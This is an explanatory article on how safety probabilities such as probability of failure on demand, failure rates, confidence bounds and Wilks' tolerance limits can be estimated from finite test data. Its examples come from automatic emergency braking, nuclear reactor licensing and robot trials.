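# Probability of safe operation as a safety metric, and what finite operational data can show

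## What the different safety probabilities measure

Engineers often express the safety of a machine as a probability. For a nuclear reactor's emergency shutdown system, it may be the probability that the system works when needed, and for an airliner, the probability of a flight without a dangerous failure. The evidence is always a finite record of tests, hours or miles and any failures in it, but the claim is about future operation. Which claims can such a record support, and are they strong enough to justify putting the machine into use?

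Several different safety probabilities have similar names, and an operating record that is enough to determine one can leave another highly uncertain. An ordinary piece of car equipment illustrates the differences.

### One brake, several measures

An automatic emergency brake uses cameras, radar or both to detect an imminent collision. It applies the brakes if the driver has not, and adds force if the driver has braked too gently. Carmakers now fit one to nearly every vehicle up to 10,000 pounds that they sell in the United States, according to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026).

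A *demand* is an occasion when the brake must act. The *output* is what the assessor measures on that occasion, such as the speed at which the car hits the obstacle (zero if it stops in time). The *acceptance region* is the set of output values that count as safe. Lénárd Pál and Mihály Makai, who worked on nuclear reactor safety analysis, use that term in *Statistical considerations on safety analysis* (2005). In *Remarks on the Statistical Aspects of the Safety Analysis* (2013), they use *safety probability* for p, the unknown probability that an output falls within its limit.

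Statistics cannot determine where the acceptance region should end. The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), chose the strictest region available. Its *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) requires that the car not touch the test vehicle or pedestrian dummy at all. The corresponding United Nations regulation requires zero contact only up to about 40 km/h and allows limited impact speeds above that. This choice can greatly change the measured success rate. In one of NHTSA's research tests, a 2023 Toyota Corolla Hybrid followed a braking car at 80 km/h. It stopped in time in two of five runs and hit the target at roughly 5 km/h or less in the other three. The car therefore succeeded in two of five runs under a no-contact criterion, but would have succeeded in all five if impacts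 up to 10 km/h were allowed.

The carmakers' trade group, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, wanted to permit pedestrian impacts of up to 25 km/h in the faster tests, arguing that the risk of serious injury would stay well below 10%. NHTSA replied that striking a person is unacceptable at any speed. In preliminary tests, however, 2025 models had trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light, according to NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*. In November 2026 the agency proposed moving the main compliance date from 2029 to 2031.

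One demand can also have several outputs. An assessor might set one limit on impact speed and another on how hard the car brakes, since braking harder than necessary can lead to a collision from behind. The safety probability is the probability that both outputs are acceptable on the same demand. Pál and Makai warn that checking each limit separately does not establish this probability. If each output is acceptable on 95% of demands, both are acceptable on 90% to 95%, depending on how often the unacceptable outputs coincide.

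Now give the brake some invented figures. It avoids contact on 99% of demands, its driver meets a demand once every 50,000 miles on average, and four demands in a thousand call for harder braking than the car can physically deliver. Here is its safety in each of the measures:

| Measure | Definition | The example brake |
|---|---|---|
| Safety probability (p) | Probability that one output, or one joint set of outputs, lies in the acceptance region | 0.99 |
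| Probability of failure on demand (pfd) | Probability that the system fails on one demand; equal to 1 − p when every unacceptable output counts as a failure | 0.01 |
| Failure rate | Expected number of failures per hour, mile or other unit of exposure | 1 per 5 million miles |
| Exceedance probability | Probability that a measured quantity passes a given limit | 0.004, for braking demand beyond the car's capacity |
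| Probability of safe operation over a period | Probability that no failure of the stated kind occurs in a stated amount of future operation | 0.96 over 200,000 miles |

Converting the measure in one row to the measure in another requires extra information. The failure rate is the pfd multiplied by the frequency of demands, which depends on the driver and the roads as much as on the car. A driver who follows too closely and creates five times as many demands will have five times the failure rate with an identical brake.

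When the exceedance probability is the chance that a demand exceeds what the system can handle, it is only a lower bound on the pfd. A car travelling at 50 km/h that begins to brake 20 metres from a stationary obstacle must decelerate at about 4.8 m/s² to stop in time. At 12 metres it needs about 8 m/s². Suppose the car can manage 7 m/s², the constant braking that *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) assumes in a worked example from BMW's first "eyes-off" driving system. Every demand above 7 m/s² then ends in a collision, but the car will also fail on easier demands if its sensors miss the obstacle. The exceedance probability equals the pfd when the measured quantity is the system's output and the acceptance region is every value up to the limit.

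### Which measure suits which system

In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) choose a measure for each system according to how it can cause harm. A reactor's emergency shutdown system is needed only when another system enters a dangerous condition, so the relevant measure is the probability of failure on demand. A controller that continuously steers a hazardous process has no separate demands to count, so a failure rate suits it better. When a mission has a natural length, the useful measure is the probability of completing it without a failure.

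The emergency brake belongs in two of these groups. As protection against a collision, it resembles the shutdown system. But it can also brake hard for no reason on any mile of any trip, perhaps because its sensors register a steel plate in the road as an obstacle. Needless braking therefore needs to be measured as a rate per mile. NHTSA is now asking the industry for data on this fault, which a pfd does not measure, however low it is.

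The unit of exposure also matters. Littlewood and Strigini point out that safety-related failures of flight controls are most likely at take-off and landing, so a rate per flight may make more sense than a rate per hour. A system that fails once in a million flights, always during landing, fails once in ten million hours if each flight lasts ten hours, but once in a million hours if each lasts one hour. An airline that applied the hourly rate from the ten-hour flights to the one-hour flights would understate its risk tenfold. Littlewood and Strigini treat the choice of measure as a matter of judgement.

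### One output or a whole period

Pál and Makai use "probability of safe operation" for a single output, but the phrase can also refer to a whole stretch of use, which is what aviation engineers usually mean. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), for example, cites an aerospace guideline that defines reliability as the probability of performing a required function without failure for a specified period.

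If every demand has the same safety probability p and demands are independent, the probability of n demands without a failure is pⁿ. For a constant failure rate λ over an exposure t, the probability of no failure is e^(−λt). The example car meets about four demands in 200,000 miles, so its probability of avoiding contact in all of them is 0.99⁴, or about 0.96. A thousand such cars meet about 4,000 demands. About 40 of those are expected to end in contact, and the probability that none does is effectively zero. A manufacturer could therefore truthfully advertise 99% safety per demand for the brake, while a regulator responsible for the whole fleet could be almost certain of collisions.

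Very small rates add up in the same way. Littlewood and Strigini cite a figure of about 0.1 for the probability of at least one catastrophic failure across 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, at the often-quoted airliner limit of one such failure in a billion hours.

A period claim therefore means little unless it specifies the period. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) treats a complete flight as one demand and estimates that an aircraft type makes perhaps 100 million to a billion flights in its lifetime, compared with about a thousand test flights before certification. A test programme of that size could not justify a claim about the whole lifetime. The paper proposes starting with a claim about only the first six months of a small fleet's operation, then extending it as safe flights accumulate.

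### The chance of failure and the uncertainty about it

So far we have treated the brake's pfd as a known number. In practice nobody knows it, so we need a second kind of probability. In the standard terms, which Werling and colleagues use, *aleatoric* uncertainty is the chance in the events themselves, such as whether a pedestrian steps into the lane or the brakes fail on this particular stop. More data will not make either event rarer. *Epistemic* uncertainty is lack of knowledge, which data does reduce. In one of their examples, a sensor misses a pedestrian with some fixed probability. Whether it misses the next one is a matter of chance, but engineers can learn about the probability by recording more encounters.

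A single probability of failure can combine the chance that a system has a fault with the chance that the fault causes a failure. This does no harm for a single demand, but it can mislead badly over a long period. In a hypothetical example, engineers know that brake A fails on one demand in a thousand. They give brake B a 90% probability of having no fault and a 10% probability of having a fault that makes it fail on one demand in a hundred. Both brakes have a 0.001 probability of failing on the next demand. Over the next 1,000 demands, however, the probability of never failing is only about 0.37 for brake A but about 0.90 for brake B.

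The gap arises because brake B either has the fault on every demand or on none. If it has no fault, it will work on all thousand demands, and if it has the fault, it will almost certainly fail on at least one. Testing can reveal whether B has the fault, but there is nothing left to learn about A. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) shows the same pattern mathematically, treating success over a required number of future demands as a separate claim. As that number grows, the probability of success that the assessor can guarantee falls towards the lowest defensible probability that the software has no faults.

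### Confidence levels and posterior confidence

There are two ways to put a number on epistemic uncertainty, and both produce sentences containing the word "confidence".

A frequentist treats p as a fixed unknown number. The assessor observes some demands and uses a set procedure to calculate a lower bound for p. A different batch of demands could have given a different bound. A *confidence level* of 95% means that if many assessors repeated the exercise on the same brake, at least 95% of them would get a bound at or below p. The 95% is how often the procedure works, not the probability that this particular bound is correct.

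Littlewood and Strigini find that interpretation "rather contrived", because it appeals to experiments that nobody has performed. They prefer the Bayesian approach, in which assessors express their beliefs about p before the trials as a probability distribution, the *prior*, and update it with the results to get a *posterior*. A *posterior confidence* of 95% means that, given the prior and the record, the probability is 0.95 that p is at least as high as the stated value, which is what most people take "confidence" to mean. Assessors can also calculate a probability for the event that matters, such as the next thousand hours passing without a failure.

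*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), a study of autonomous vehicles, notes that the standard Bayesian method needs a complete prior distribution. An assessor may honestly be able to state only part of one, such as 80% confidence that the failure rate is below one in a thousand. Delseny and colleagues relay the view that the frequentist interpretation of probability is preferable when an event is likely to occur in repeated trials, but unusable for the rare, severe failures that matter most to safety assessors. Littlewood and Strigini expect the two approaches to give numerical results within a factor of ten of each other unless the Bayesian starts from very strong beliefs.

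In "99% safe with 95% confidence", the 99% means that the brake gives an acceptable output on at least 99% of demands. The 95% describes how strongly the evidence supports that claim. Redesigning the brake could change the first figure, while further successful trials could raise the second without any change to the brake. Not every statement of confidence has both parts. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments* (2018) gives the example of an assessor who might be 80% confident that a robot will have no catastrophic failure in a certain situation, or 90% confident that the probability of one is below 0.001. The second assessor is more confident but accepts that a failure is possible.

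The same record can support different pairs of probability and confidence level. Pál and Makai show that a set of computer runs that supports a claimed probability of 95% with 95% confidence also supports one of 98% with about 70% confidence. Anyone who compares two products on the claimed probability alone could easily prefer the one with weaker evidence.

On the Bayesian reading, the remaining 5% is the probability that the brake's reliability is below 99%, but the statement doesn't specify how far below. In the worst case, a brake below 99% never works, and the probability of success on the next demand is then 0.95 × 0.99, or about 0.94. To justify a higher figure, the assessor needs further reason to believe that a brake below 99% is not far below it.

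## Estimating the probability of acceptable output from trials

The simplest way to support a claim such as "95% safe with 95% confidence" is to count the trials that give acceptable output. Pál and Makai worked out the method for nuclear safety analysis, where engineers simulate accidents on a computer because they can't stage them in a real reactor. Some of the model's inputs are uncertain, such as the roughness of a wall or the number of bubbles in a given volume of water. The engineers choose a probability distribution for each of these inputs, and the computer draws new values before every run, so the outputs vary. In *Remarks on statistical aspects of safety analysis of complex systems*, Pál and Makai (2002) count the acceptable runs and calculate a lower bound on the safety probability p. They call this a sign test because it uses only the sign of the difference between the output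 and its limit.

The method works for any distribution of outputs, provided the runs are independent and p stays constant. The number of acceptable runs then follows the binomial distribution, like the number of heads in repeated tosses of a biased coin. Both conditions are easy to meet on a computer. For example, *CORE-RL* (2026), which applies a bound of this kind to learned control programs, resets its simulator to a fresh random state before each episode so that nothing carries over.

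Counting acceptable runs ignores how close each one came to failure. A car that stops one centimetre from a pedestrian counts the same as one that stops ten metres away. Tolerance limits keep that difference because they use the output values themselves. The bound also covers only the randomness that the engineers put into the runs. If the model leaves out a way for the coolant to boil off, running it more times will not reveal the omission.

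### Tests without a failure

For the emergency brake, a run might be a staged demand on a test track, with the speed, obstacle and lighting drawn at random. Suppose that the brake avoids contact in all N runs. If its true p were exactly γ, the probability of such a record would be γ^N, and for any lower p it would be smaller still. An assessor who claims "p is at least γ" after every perfect record will therefore pass a brake that falls short of γ at most a fraction γ^N of the time. This gives the zero-failure formula:

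confidence = 1 − γ^N

The 95/95 criterion requires 95% confidence that at least 95% of outcomes are acceptable, so 0.95^N must be no more than 0.05. N must therefore be at least ln 0.05 / ln 0.95, or about 58.4. With 58 runs the confidence is 94.9%, and with 59 it is 95.2%. Pál and Makai round down to 58 but note that engineers use 59.

A stronger claim about p requires many more runs. At 95% confidence, raising γ from 0.95 to 0.99 increases the number of runs needed from 59 to 299, and raising it to 0.999 increases the number to 2,995. In general, cutting the tolerated failure probability by a factor of ten takes about ten times as many runs. Raising the confidence level adds far fewer. Going from 95% to 99% confidence that p is at least 0.95 takes 31 more runs, for a total of 90.

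Good systems can also fail the test. The example brake, with its p of 0.99, comfortably meets the 95/95 criterion, but its chance of completing 59 runs without a failure is 0.99^59, or 55%. To have a 95% chance of passing, a brake would have to fail no more than about once in 1,150 demands.

### Tests with some failures

A test that tolerates a few failures needs a more general bound, which C. J. Clopper and E. S. Pearson published in 1934. For k acceptable runs out of N and a confidence level β, the lower bound p_L is the value of p at which a result at least this good would have probability 1 − β:

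Σ C(N, j) p_L^j (1 − p_L)^(N−j) = 1 − β, summed from j = k to N

Here C(N, j) is the number of ways to choose which j of the N runs are acceptable. When every run is acceptable, only the last term remains, giving the zero-failure formula p_L^N = 1 − β. With one failure in 100 runs, the equation becomes p_L^100 + 100 p_L^99 (1 − p_L) = 0.05, and the solution is p_L = 0.9534.

At 95% confidence, 100 successes in 100 runs give a lower bound of 0.9705 on the success probability, 99 give 0.9534, 98 give 0.9384 and 96 give 0.9108. (Pál and Makai print 0.9704 and 0.9383 because they sometimes truncate instead of rounding.) A brake with 98 successes misses the 95/95 criterion because its lower bound is below 0.95, even though its observed success rate is 98%.

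The same equation gives the smallest test that supports a claim when the assessor decides beforehand how many failures to allow:

| Confidence level | Claimed p | No failures | Up to one failure | Up to two failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.90 | 22 | 38 | 52 |
| 90% | 0.95 | 45 | 77 | 105 |
| 90% | 0.99 | 230 | 388 | 531 |
| 95% | 0.90 | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 95% | 0.99 | 299 | 473 | 628 |
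| 99% | 0.90 | 44 | 64 | 81 |
| 99% | 0.95 | 90 | 130 | 165 |
| 99% | 0.99 | 459 | 662 | 838 |

Larger tests pass good systems more often without making it easier for bad ones to pass. The example brake passes the 59-run test 55% of the time, the 93-run test 76% of the time, and the 124-run test 87% of the time. A manufacturer who trusts the product may well prefer to pay for a longer test.

### A Bayesian version

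Pál and Makai also give a Bayesian calculation. It starts from a uniform prior, which treats every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally plausible before the test. After N acceptable runs, the posterior density at a value u is proportional to u^N. The share of it that lies above a required value ω is

posterior confidence = 1 − ω^(N+1)

The only difference from the zero-failure formula is that N + 1 replaces N. The uniform prior has exactly the effect of one extra acceptable run, even when the record contains failures. Every number of runs in the table therefore falls by one, so 58 runs without a failure are enough for 95/95. The bounds also change little. For 96 successes in 100 runs, the bound rises from 0.9108 to 0.9117.

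The published table of Bayesian test sizes contains errors and is worth recalculating before use. For 90% confidence that p is at least 0.90 with one failure, it lists 31 runs, but the correct number is 37. Nine other entries are one run short, apparently because Pál and Makai rounded down. The 2005 paper reprints the same figures.

The uniform prior implies even odds, before the first run, that the brake fails more than half the time. That is an unreasonable belief about a brake, despite the close agreement. An engineer with good evidence from design and earlier testing could justify a more favourable prior and would then need fewer runs.

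A full prior specifies how bad the brake might be if it falls short, which a confidence statement alone does not. After 58 runs without a failure, the uniform prior gives a probability of 59/60, or about 0.983, that the next run will be acceptable.

### Several outputs in one test

In the sign test, a run with several outputs is a success only if all of them are acceptable. The calculation is otherwise unchanged, with p as the joint safety probability. The number of runs required doesn't depend on the number of outputs, so 59 runs with every output within limits satisfy 95/95 whether there are two outputs or twenty.

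A simulation by Pál and Makai shows that checking outputs one at a time can overstate the probability that all of them are acceptable. They drew 100 pairs of values from normal distributions with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and accepted values between −2 and 2. In the first sample, the two outputs had a correlation of only 0.1. Each output fell outside the limits twice, but never both in the same run, so four runs failed. An analyst who checks either output alone counts 98 successes and gets a lower bound of 0.9384. Checking both together gives 96 successes and a lower bound of 0.9108.

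The second sample, with a correlation of 0.7, is more worrying because each output meets the 95/95 criterion by itself but the pair fails. Each output broke its limits once, again in different runs, so each has a bound of 0.9534, but the joint bound is 0.9384.

Pál and Makai attribute the discrepancy to statistical dependence between the outputs. They advise analysts to test for dependence first and to assess the outputs separately if they find none. That advice seems mistaken, or at least incomplete, because the discrepancy arises whenever violations fall in different runs, which also happens with independent outputs. Strong positive dependence makes the discrepancy smaller, because violations then tend to occur in the same run. Whether or not the outputs are dependent, it is safer to count the runs in which all of them are acceptable.

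If only the separate counts for each output were kept, an analyst can get a joint bound by adding the failure probabilities, but it is weaker. For 98 successes in 100, the lower bound at 97.5% confidence is 0.9296, which allows a failure probability of up to 0.0704 for each output. At least one of the two outputs could then fail on up to 14.1% of runs, so the joint bound is only 0.859 at 95% confidence. Keeping the results of each run together would have given a bound of 0.9108 for the same data.

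### When unsafe states are rare

Pál and Makai also constructed an imaginary device to show how much a passed test can miss. The device has 2,500 states and breaks its safety limit in 25 of them (1%), slightly in 12, moderately in 10 and severely in three. Each run picks a state at random. They tried three test sizes and repeated each test 100 times.

With 59 runs per test, 55 of the 100 tests found no violation, matching the expected rate of 0.99^59, or about 55%. With 90 runs, 45 tests found none, compared with an expected 40. With 458 runs, only one test found none, matching the expected rate of 0.99^458, or about 1%.

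Severe violations were harder to find. They appeared in seven of the 59-run tests, nine of the 90-run tests and 44 of the 458-run tests. Even a 458-run test, about eight times the usual size, was more likely than not to miss the most dangerous states.

Pál and Makai say that a test without violations leads the analyst to conclude falsely that the device is safe. But the 95/95 claim is true of this device, since 99% of its states are acceptable. The analyst would be mistaken only if they read the claim as "no state is unsafe", because the criterion allows unsafe outcomes on up to one run in twenty, however severe they are.

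Random sampling is also a poor way to find one particular state. An analyst would need 7,488 random runs, about three times the number of states, to have a 95% chance of hitting the single worst cell, while checking every cell once would take 2,500. Real models have continuous inputs, so engineers can't check every state, but they can search where they suspect trouble. The unsafe cells in the example are all together in the middle of the grid, so an analyst who found one could have run its neighbours next. Those extra runs would help find faults, but the analyst couldn't add them to the random runs when calculating the bound.

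### How often the bound is right

The Clopper-Pearson bound always achieves at least its nominal confidence level, but the excess varies erratically with p. Pál and Makai consider this a weakness of their own method.

This happens because the number of successes is a whole number. A test of 100 runs can give only 101 different bounds, the highest of which is 0.9705. If the true p is 0.98, every possible bound is below it, so the procedure is always right. If p is 0.954, the bound is too high only when all 100 runs succeed, so the procedure is right 99.1% of the time. If p is 0.953, the bound is also too high when exactly one run fails, so the procedure is right 95.2% of the time.

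*Binomial confidence intervals for rare events* (2021) reports that many statisticians regard Clopper-Pearson as the "gold standard" but that it is generally too cautious unless the sample is quite large. There are several well-known alternatives:

- The Wald interval takes the observed success rate and adds and subtracts a multiple of its estimated standard error.
- The Wilson interval contains every p that would put the observed rate within a set number of standard errors, calculated at that p. Pál and Makai use it as an approximation for tests of more than 50 runs.
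- The Agresti-Coull interval adds two successes and two failures to the record and then applies the Wald formula.
- The Jeffreys interval is Bayesian, with a prior that favours values of p near 0 and 1.
- The mid-p method, which *Locally correct confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2021) examines, changes the Clopper-Pearson equation by counting only half the probability of the observed result.

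For small samples, a much-cited review by Brown and colleagues recommends Wilson or Jeffreys. That is reasonable for someone estimating a proportion that could be anywhere between 0 and 1, who wants an interval that is right about 95% of the time on average. A safety assessor usually needs only a lower bound, from a record with few failures or none, and there the methods differ greatly. The table shows how many runs without a failure each one would accept as proof of 95/95, using its one-sided 95% bound:

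| Method | Runs without a failure | Chance that a system with p just below 0.95 passes |
|---|---|---|
| Clopper-Pearson | 59 | 4.8% |
| Uniform prior | 58 | 5.1% |
| Wilson | 52 | 6.9% |
| Mid-p | 45 | 9.9% |
| Jeffreys | 38 | 14.2% |
| Wald | 1 | 95% |

The Wald method gives an absurd result after a perfect record. Its estimated standard error is zero, so its bound is exactly 1 even after a single run. Jeffreys is a respectable method, but a regulator who accepted it here would pass a substandard brake nearly three times as often as the nominal 5%.

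*Coverage-adjusted confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2012) adjusts the Clopper-Pearson interval so that it contains p 95% of the time on average over the values of p that the analyst considers likely. If the analyst expects p to be close to 1 and is right, the adjusted interval is shorter and has better coverage than Wilson or Jeffreys. But its coverage may be poor if p is far from what the analyst expected. A safety assessor most needs a reliable interval in that case, so the extra runs that Clopper-Pearson requires seem worthwhile.

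### Robot trials

The same problem is acute in robotics, because every trial of a physical robot takes time, equipment and someone to reset the scene. *PhAIL* (Arkhangelskiy, 2026) surveyed 13 recent papers on robots controlled by vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and instructions into movements. These papers typically used 10 to 20 trials per condition, and none gave a confidence interval. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (Abuelsamen, 2026), a survey of robot hands, found that only 70 of 113 papers state how many trials a success rate is based on.

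Ten or twenty trials leave a robot's success rate very uncertain. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) gives Wilson intervals for tests of ten trials, and ten successes out of ten leave a range from 72% to 100%. For 20 successes out of 20, *Physical AI* (2026) gives a lower bound of 83.2%. This is the lower end of a two-sided 95% interval. The one-sided bound for the same record is 86.1%, so the bounds for two robots are comparable only if both follow the same convention. Distinguishing a 60% success rate from a 70% one takes about 356 trials of each robot.

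Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues (2024), in *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?*, get a tighter lower bound on the probability of success from the same trials by adding a random number between 0 and 1 to the count of successes. This smooths out the jumps between whole numbers, so the bound is right exactly 95% of the time and is as tight as any such bound can be. *Physical AI* cites a bound of 0.641 for 38 successes in 50 trials. However, two laboratories with identical records will report different bounds, and after a perfect record, one draw in twenty gives a bound of exactly 1. That may be tolerable in a research comparison, but it is hard to imagine a regulator accepting it.

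Vincent and colleagues also warn against some common habits, such as testing while the daylight fades or carrying on until enough trials have succeeded. As an example of the second, suppose that a laboratory plans 59 trials, sees one failure and extends the test to 93, the correct size for a test that allows one failure. A robot with a true success rate of 95% would pass the original test 4.8% of the time, but the option to extend raises this to 7.5%. The laboratory can no longer claim 95% confidence, although either test would have been valid by itself.

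One remedy is a bound that remains valid no matter when testing stops. Chen and Weng (2026), in *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates*, construct such a bound by imagining a gambler who starts with one unit of money and bets against a candidate success rate. If that rate is the true one, the bets are fair, and the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 units. The researchers can therefore rule out any rate against which the gambler reaches 20 units.

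The zero-failure formula is a special case. A gambler who starts with one unit and stakes everything on success, at fair odds for a rate of 0.95, multiplies the money by 1/0.95 with each success and passes 20 units on the 59th. A single failure would lose everything, so staking less is wiser, although the test then takes longer. Chen and Weng use a collection of simulators to choose the stakes. A bad simulator leads to poor bets and a wide interval, but the interval remains valid. In their experiments with 30 or fewer real samples, the intervals were on average 32% narrower than those from other methods.

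Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, use simulation more directly. They trained a robot arm to put a toy tomato on a plate, then tested it on about 120 other objects, mostly toy kitchen items. Each object got five attempts, with partial credit for steps such as a successful grasp. They repeated these attempts in simulation and also simulated attempts with hundreds of further objects. Their estimate is the average simulated score, corrected by adding the average difference between the real and simulated scores for the objects tested both ways.

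With 60 real objects alone, the 90% confidence interval for the average score was 0.187 wide. Adding 700 simulated objects narrowed it to 0.16. Matching that width with real tests alone would have taken more trials, so the method saved over 25% of the hardware work. Simulating more objects would have helped little, because the uncertainty in the correction depends on the number of real trials.

The gain also depends on how well the simulator predicts the real result for each object. In this experiment the correlation between simulated and real results was 0.72. With a second control program it was 0.59, and the saving was just over 20%. When the researchers dropped the hardest of that program's four starting positions, the correlation fell to about −0.05, and adding simulations did not narrow the interval.

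## Exceedance probabilities and tolerance limits

A sign test gives the same result whether a reactor comes within one degree of its temperature limit in every simulated accident or always stays 300 degrees below it. Engineers need the actual output values to tell these cases apart.

Engineers can calculate how often the output passes the limit, which is the exceedance probability. Or they can find the value that a chosen share of outcomes, say 95%, stay below, which is the 95% *quantile*. If this quantile is below the limit, fewer than 5% of outcomes pass the limit, so both methods give the same verdict when the distribution is known. After a finite number of runs, the quantile is uncertain, so engineers instead use a tolerance limit, which is a value computed from the sample that lies above 95% of the distribution with a stated confidence.

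### Wilks' tolerance limit

Tolerance limits come from manufacturing. Walter Shewhart, a founder of statistical quality control, wanted limits that would contain a stated share of a production line's output, and in 1941 the mathematician Samuel Wilks worked out how to set them. *Basis of Best-Estimate Plus Uncertainties (BEPU) Methodologies in Deterministic Safety Analysis* (Mendizábal Sanz, 2024), a book from Spain's nuclear regulator, gives the history and explains the method.

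Wilks' method uses only the order of the values. Sort the outputs of N independent runs from smallest to largest, and let Q be the unknown value that a share γ of all outcomes falls below. Each run has probability γ of landing below Q, whatever the shape of the distribution, so the number of runs below Q is binomial. The s-th smallest output lies above Q exactly when no more than s − 1 runs land below Q. The probability of that is

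confidence = Σ C(N, j) γ^j (1 − γ)^(N−j), summed from j = 0 to s − 1

For the largest output, s equals N, and the sum omits only the case in which every run falls below Q. The confidence is then 1 − γ^N, the same as in the zero-failure formula. The largest of 59 outputs is therefore a 95/95 tolerance limit. Using the second-largest output instead requires 93 runs, and using the third-largest requires 124.

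Some outputs can be too low as well as too high. The range from the smallest to the largest of 93 randomly sampled outputs covers at least 95% of the distribution with 95% confidence. Mendizábal Sanz describes an alternative that needs only 60 runs. The engineer runs the model once with every input at its central value, then does 59 random runs and records how far each output lies from the first. A range extending the largest of these distances above and below the first output has the same coverage and confidence. It may be wider than necessary if the first output is not near the centre of the distribution.

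### What "high probability" means in nuclear licensing

Wilks' method became standard in nuclear engineering because of a US rule, 10 CFR 50.46, on accidents in which a reactor loses its coolant, for example through a broken pipe. The plant's owner must calculate how hot the metal cladding around the fuel would get, how much of it would oxidise and how much hydrogen would form. The cladding must stay below 2,200°F (1,204°C).

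When the rule was introduced in 1974, engineers had a limited understanding of these accidents, so the regulator required the owner to use very pessimistic assumptions in the calculation and compare the result with the limit. A 1989 revision also allowed realistic models if the owner analysed their uncertainty and showed a "high level of probability" of staying within the limits.

The rule did not give a number for that probability, and it was unclear whether the probability applied to each limit separately or to all of them together. The rule also did not address the uncertainty that comes from a finite number of runs. A regulatory guide issued the same year accepted 95% for the probability but set no confidence level.

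According to Mendizábal Sanz, the confidence level was introduced with Wilks' method. The earliest realistic analyses replaced the accident code with a simplified substitute that could be run many times in little computer time. The German reactor safety organisation GRS ran the full code instead. This limited it to far fewer runs, so it used Wilks' formula at 95% confidence to account for the small sample. Much of the industry followed, including the reactor maker Westinghouse, and regulators then began to demand an explicit confidence level. The second 95 in 95/95 therefore seems to result more from limited computer time than from a judgement about acceptable risk.

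Analysts search for the worst size and position of the pipe break rather than drawing them at random, and they also assume the single equipment failure that would do the most harm. The first 95 applies only to the inputs that remain uncertain after those choices. If the model is right, the real share of coolant accidents that exceed the limit, and so may damage the core, could therefore be much lower than one in twenty.

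The confidence level is still disputed. Beyond Nuclear (2025), a group that campaigns against nuclear power, published a letter about the Palisades plant in Michigan, where an analysis of the time until the next inspection for cracks used a 95/50 criterion. According to the letter, no regulation forbids this, but it is a material departure from the more usual 95/95. At 50% confidence, a tolerance limit can be as likely to fall below the true 95% quantile as above it, and Wilks' formula requires only 14 runs, compared with 59 for 95/95.

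### A limit that changes with every repeat

Pál and Makai object that the largest of 59 outputs is itself a random number. If a second team repeats the analysis with 59 new runs, the new maximum is as likely to be above the original as below it. A regulator who checks an owner's calculation independently will therefore find a smaller safety margin half the time, even if nobody made a mistake.

To show how much the maximum can vary, Pál and Makai replaced the accident code with random draws from a skewed (lognormal) distribution whose true 95% quantile is 27.7. In their first sample of 59, the maximum was about 45. They then drew 1,000 more samples of the same size, whose maxima ranged from 22.0 to 132.3. The first maximum was higher than most by chance, and 234 of the new maxima exceeded 45, close to the 233 that the distribution predicts.

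The method nevertheless worked as intended. About 940 of the 1,000 maxima were above the true quantile, close to the expected 952. The guarantee covers only how often the tolerance limit is too low, so the limit can still be far too high.

Blatman, Delage and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistic risk bounds for the characterization of radiological contamination*, point out that a lower-ranked output varies less but takes more runs. The table applies this to Pál and Makai's distribution:

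| Output used as the limit | Runs | Median limit | Range of the middle 90% of repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest | 59 | 38 | 28 to 58 |
| Second largest | 93 | 35 | 28 to 46 |
| Third largest | 124 | 34 | 28 to 42 |

All three are valid 95/95 limits, so each exceeds 27.7 in about 95% of repeats. Roughly doubling the number of runs halves the spread, almost entirely by lowering the highest values. With more runs, an owner is therefore less likely to report an alarming figure for a safe plant.

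Mendizábal Sanz sees some merit in the wide spread, because it tends to produce results nearer the acceptance limit than a more precise method would, and a regulator may welcome the extra caution. In the example, the median tolerance limit from 59 runs is well above the true quantile. But the amount of caution depends on chance, so one team may report 28 and another 58 for the same plant. A regulator who wants a fixed margin would do better to lower the acceptance limit.

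Pál and Makai also complain that the same sample supports many pairs of probability and confidence level besides 95/95. This is a good reason to fix the pair before the analysis, as regulators do, but it isn't evidence that any of the resulting claims is wrong.

### The same decision by either method

Pál and Makai recommend replacing the tolerance limit with the sign test. For a single output, both methods accept the same reactors when given the same data. The largest output value is below the acceptance limit exactly when no run exceeds the limit, and in general the r-th largest is below it exactly when fewer than r runs exceed it. This is why 59, 93 and 124 are also the sizes of the binomial tests that allow no failures, one failure and two failures.

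The sign test is no more repeatable than comparing the sample maximum with the acceptance limit. In Pál and Makai's earlier version of the experiment, four samples of 100 runs from the same distribution had maxima of 33.3, 38.3, 35.9 and 53.1. If the acceptance limit were 40, three of the samples would count as safe and one would not. A sign test that allowed no failures would give the same verdicts. About 99.1% of this distribution lies below 40, so the imaginary device easily meets the 95% requirement. Yet either method would reject it in about 40% of 59-run tests.

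The methods differ in the number that the engineer reports. The tolerance limit is in degrees or metres per second, so anyone can compare it with an acceptance limit, including one that the regulator sets later. The sign test bounds the probability of staying within one particular limit. Pál and Makai are right that engineers should not present the maximum as a fixed property of the reactor, but their objection is to how people read the number, and it is no reason to expect better decisions from the sign test.

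Blatman and colleagues had measurements of radioactive caesium on 21 waste objects and wanted to know what share of all such objects exceeded 100 becquerels per square centimetre. The two highest readings were 79.67 and 156.67. Wilks' formula applies only at measured values, which they regard as its major drawback, so it gave them no result at 100. They applied other inequalities to resampled data and concluded that the share was below 44.8%, 26.5% or 23.3%, depending on what they assumed about the shape of the distribution.

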